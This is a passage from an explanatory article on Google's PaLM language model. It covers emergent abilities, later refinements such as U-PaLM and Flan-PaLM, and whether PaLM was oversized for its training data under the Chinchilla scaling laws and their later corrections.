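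*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities also appear abruptly at unpredictable steps of training, while the overall loss falls smoothly. One proposed explanation is that a model learns many separate skills, each suddenly, and the many small jumps add up to a smooth curve. This would reconcile Google's two claims, since the average over many tasks could rise steadily while single tasks jumped.

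The current view is that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all of them (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026). It is still unclear which jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

### More from the same model

Even where a jump is real, size may not be the only way to get it. Wei, Tay and colleagues found 14 BIG-bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA, which had more parameters and used more training compute, were close to guessing. Better training data and PaLM's treatment of digits are possible reasons.

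Tay and colleagues at Google then improved PaLM itself by training it on another 1.3 billion tokens from the same mixture of text, 0.16% of the original amount. PaLM had originally been trained only to predict the next token, but the new training also had it fill in missing passages. The resulting model, U-PaLM, averaged 67.7% on 21 difficult BIG-bench tasks, up from 64.3%, and scored 86.1% on a test of recognizing sarcasm, up from 69.1%. On Navigate, which asks whether a series of moves leads back to the start, the 8-billion-parameter U-PaLM scored higher than the original 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

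Google made Flan-PaLM with a different kind of further training. *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022) reports that Google trained PaLM on more than 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions, some with worked reasoning. This added only 0.2% to PaLM's compute but improved results on tasks outside the new training set. It also made the model easier to use, since plain PaLM sometimes repeated a question instead of answering it.

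Combining the two methods produced a model that outperformed PaLM by 10% across four sets of tests. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 75.4%, compared with PaLM's 69.3%. Part of that gain came from the test procedure, in which the new model wrote out its reasoning several times and Google took the most common answer. The two methods were such small additions that they could hardly have taught the model most of what it needed for these tests, so PaLM's first scores understated what it had already learned.

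Any attempt to predict abilities from compute alone has the same problem. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that average trends are sometimes stable, but models with similar training compute can differ widely on a particular kind of task. Later training and the choice of data explain some of the difference.

### GSM8K and BIG-bench since PaLM

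Leading models now score too high on GSM8K for it to distinguish between them. OpenAI reported 92% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic reported 96.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. PaLM's 58% was just short of the 60% that Google gave as the average for children aged 9 to 12.

BIG-bench became outdated quickly too. Biderman, who had contributed a task to it, wrote in 2022 that it might last less time than its creators intended. BIG-Bench Hard replaced it and was a standard test of reasoning for several years, until it also became too easy. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) introduced a successor whose questions are longer, require more reasoning steps, and are harder to answer by shortcuts or guessing.

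## Was PaLM too large for the data it was trained on?

PaLM was too large for its data if the aim was the lowest loss for the compute. Google trained it on 1.4 tokens per parameter, while a DeepMind study published six days before PaLM's announcement found that the best ratio was about 20. According to DeepMind's loss formula, a smaller model trained on more text could have matched PaLM's loss with between a third and three fifths of the compute. The three-fifths figure is more reliable because it uses a later correction to the formula.

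### The 2020 rule

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the model's size has to halve the amount of text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) worked out which balance gives the lowest loss. They recommended training very large models on a fairly modest amount of text and stopping well before the loss levels off. Under their rule, the best number of parameters grows as compute^0.73 and the number of tokens as compute^0.27, so ten times the compute means 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens.

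Most of the large models that followed were consistent with this advice. GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG ranged threefold in size, but each was trained on only 270 to 300 billion tokens.

The forum post *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* described PaLM's balance of size and data as very similar to what OpenAI had recommended based on its scaling laws. Compared with GPT-3, though, Google put more of the added compute into data than OpenAI's rule called for. PaLM had eight times GPT-3's compute, which works out to about 800 billion parameters and 530 billion tokens under that rule. Google chose 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens. It increased both at nearly the same rate, as DeepMind was about to recommend, but it was scaling up from GPT-3's ratio of only 1.7 tokens per parameter.

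### DeepMind's Chinchilla study

DeepMind was then a separate laboratory under the same parent company as Google. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models there, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best balance in three ways:

- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
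- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Plotted against size, the loss forms a valley, and the best size is at the bottom.
- They fitted a single formula for the loss to all the runs.

The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size, compared with 0.73 in the 2020 rule, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The projections from the training curves are 20 to 22 tokens per parameter for models of almost any size, which is where the rule of thumb of 20 comes from.

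Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers lower it during a run, and the final loss is best when the rate reaches its lowest point just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and took some losses from partway through, when the rate was still high. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with their own schedules. This made small budgets seem to need more text than they did, so the need for text appeared to grow slowly with compute. Many of the 2020 models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

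DeepMind tested its rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. It did better on nearly every test, including MMLU, where it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%.

### A smaller PaLM with more text

Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged in the final version of their paper that PaLM did better than Chinchilla. They added that PaLM used about 5 times the compute and was nearly 8 times as large, which made it harder to use. The usual formula for training compute gives a ratio of 4.3.

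At 20 tokens per parameter, PaLM's compute works out to a model with about 145 billion parameters trained on 2.9 trillion tokens. The Decoder, a news site, reported a nearly identical design from DeepMind's researchers, with 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. It wrote that this model could match PaLM, but by DeepMind's rule it should do better with the same compute. Keeping 540 billion parameters and raising the data to the same ratio would take 10.8 trillion tokens and 14 times PaLM's compute.

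DeepMind's loss formula gives an estimate of how much better the smaller design would be:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens. The constants in the paper are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

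These constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published graph. They refitted the formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original researchers confirmed that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit even worse. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with DeepMind's other two methods and with the Chinchilla model itself, while the new constants imply about 20.

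The table puts both designs into both versions of the formula. All the results are calculations.

| Constants | Design | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | PaLM: 540 billion parameters, 0.78 trillion tokens | 0.042 | 0.192 | 1.924 |
| Original | Alternative: 145 billion, 2.9 trillion | 0.065 | 0.133 | 1.888 |
| Refit | PaLM | 0.040 | 0.093 | 1.950 |
| Refit | Alternative | 0.063 | 0.058 | 1.938 |

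PaLM's proportions cost it 0.036 in loss with the original constants and 0.012 with the refit. In other words, the alternative would typically give the correct next token a probability 3.6% or 1.2% higher. These are small differences, but the loss falls so slowly with scale that they are worth a lot of compute:

- With the original constants, a model with 84 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens would match PaLM on 33% of its compute.
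- With the refit, it would take about 110 billion parameters, 2.2 trillion tokens and 58% of the compute.

DeepMind's original constants, without the rounding, give 38%. Finnveden's *PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* put PaLM about half an order of magnitude lower in compute on DeepMind's scale, which is also about a third. This estimate does not independently support the lower figure because it relies on DeepMind's scaling laws from before the correction.

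Even the 58% is a rough estimate, because the largest models in DeepMind's experiments had about 16 billion parameters and PaLM is more than 30 times larger. DeepMind also fitted the formula to its own text and tokens, while Google used a different mixture and vocabulary. The losses in the table therefore don't predict PaLM's actual loss, and the comparison between the two designs is more useful than either number alone. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite work in which better text lowered the best ratio.

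The basic finding has held up better than the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget experiment on a public web dataset and on computer code and got similar results. Google's PaLM 2 team later found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found the Chinchilla study's guidance robust.

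### What Google knew, and what text it had

William Fedus, a member of the PaLM team, agreed with the criticism almost at once. In a Twitter thread, he praised the model but wrote that "540B parameters is too large for this compute budget" (quoted in InfoQ's *Google Trains 540 Billion Parameter AI Language Model PaLM*, 2022). DeepMind (2022) said much the same about large language models in general in an April 2022 blog post.

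The timing is part of Google's defense. Training took at least 50 days, so it must have begun by mid-February 2022, about six weeks before DeepMind's paper appeared. Google would have had to choose the model's size even earlier, when the 2020 rule was the best published guidance.

However, DeepMind had the result before publishing it, and outside observers disagreed about whether Google Brain, the team behind PaLM, had heard of it. Some took PaLM as a sign that the two laboratories barely shared their findings, while others believed that all the major developers had already worked out the same rule independently. Neither side had firm evidence. Narang and Chowdhery compared PaLM with Chinchilla, so Google had Chinchilla's scores by 4 April, but that doesn't show what the team knew when it chose PaLM's size.

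The supply of text was a more practical limit. The alternative design needs 2.9 trillion tokens, nearly four times what Google used. DeepMind could not have supplied that much without repetition either, because its whole collection held about 2.4 trillion tokens. That total is calculated from Hoffmann and colleagues' figures for how many times Chinchilla's training went through each part of the collection, which range from 0.13 times for code to 3.4 times for Wikipedia.

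Google could have used its text more than once. It continued training the 62-billion-parameter PaLM on repeated text, and Tay and colleagues say this brought small gains, though less than fresh text would have. Google could also have collected more text, since it reportedly had 3.6 trillion tokens for PaLM 2 a year later. Limited data may explain why Google didn't train a 145-billion-parameter model on 2.9 trillion tokens in early 2022, but it doesn't make 540 billion the right size, because a developer with a fixed amount of text can also train a smaller model and spend less.

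### The cost of running it

An oversized model takes more computation and memory to run after training. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so PaLM needs 3.7 times as many operations per token as a model with 145 billion parameters. The smaller model's parameters would also fit on nine TPU v4 chips instead of 32.

PaLM's extra operations would equal the compute of its entire training run after the two models had each processed a calculated 3.2 trillion tokens for users. A research model that few people use may never process that many tokens. For a product with many users, running costs can matter more than training costs.

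### U-PaLM and PaLM 2

Google first made PaLM more efficient without changing its size. In 2022, Tay and colleagues took three saved copies of the unfinished model and trained them a little further on filling in missing passages. The result, U-PaLM, reached the finished PaLM's average score on 26 tasks with about half the compute, which they estimated as about 4.4 million fewer chip-hours. In the best comparison, PaLM had used 2.35 times as much compute as the U-PaLM that matched it.

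Most of this saving came from changing the training objective, so it doesn't measure how inefficient PaLM's ratio of tokens to parameters was. However, the benefit shrank late in training for the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, which had nearly 100 tokens per parameter, as the model stopped improving, while it was still growing at the end for the 540-billion-parameter model. Tay and colleagues attribute this to the large model having significant room to improve beyond 780 billion tokens, and they call its ratio of tokens to parameters relatively low.

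PaLM 2, announced in May 2023, was smaller than PaLM and trained on more text. Google wrote in *Introducing PaLM 2* (2023) that progress was "not as simple as 'bigger is better'". It attributed the new model's better performance and lower serving cost to compute-optimal scaling, which increases model size and training data in proportion.

Google did not publish PaLM 2's size. Internal documents obtained by CNBC put it at 340 billion parameters, and Google declined to comment. Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors* repeats CNBC's figure of 3.6 trillion training tokens. If both numbers are right, PaLM 2 had 10.6 tokens per parameter, which is seven times PaLM's ratio but half of DeepMind's, and its training used 2.9 times as much compute as PaLM's. Google also changed the training text, the architecture and the training tasks, so we can't tell how much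 of the improvement came from the higher ratio of tokens to parameters.

### Beyond 20 tokens per parameter

Developers now often deliberately train on far more tokens per parameter than DeepMind's ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who also care about running costs choose a smaller model and train it for longer. For example, the published compute for the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, the open model from 2025, implies about 16 trillion training tokens, or some 230 per parameter.

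The refitted formula shows why this is attractive. By calculation, a model with 44 billion parameters trained on 9.6 trillion tokens would use the same training compute as PaLM and reach almost exactly the same loss. Its ratio, about 220 tokens per parameter, is roughly as far above the optimum as PaLM's is below it, but it would need only a twelfth of PaLM's operations for every token it processed. Models that are too small or too large both waste some training compute, but those that are too large also need more compute every time they are used.

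Researchers have tried to find the best model size given the costs of both training and running it. Some of that work used DeepMind's faulty constants, according to Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, so its exact recommendations need recalculating. Whatever the constants, the case for a smaller model gets stronger as more people use it.

### How far efficiency has moved since

Balancing model size and training data better is one of many ways to get more from the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated the combined effect of such improvements by placing 179 models on one capability scale, using scores from 38 benchmarks. Within three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, the paper found that compute alone raised capability by an average of 0.168 points each time it grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Leading models improved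 by another 0.297 points a year beyond what compute explained. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama families separately give 4, 5 and 20, and the full range is 1 (no improvement) to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an earlier study that found a factor of 2 to 6 a year.

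Compounding makes the uncertainty much larger. From PaLM's announcement to December 2025, a sixfold yearly gain compounds to about 700-fold, and a twofold yearly gain to 13-fold. A developer could then have matched PaLM with between roughly 3.5×10^21 and 2×10^23 operations.

By the estimates above, PaLM's size relative to its training data raised the compute it needed by a factor of 1.7 to 3. General progress makes up for that in four to seven months at a sixfold yearly gain, or nine to 19 months at a twofold yearly gain.
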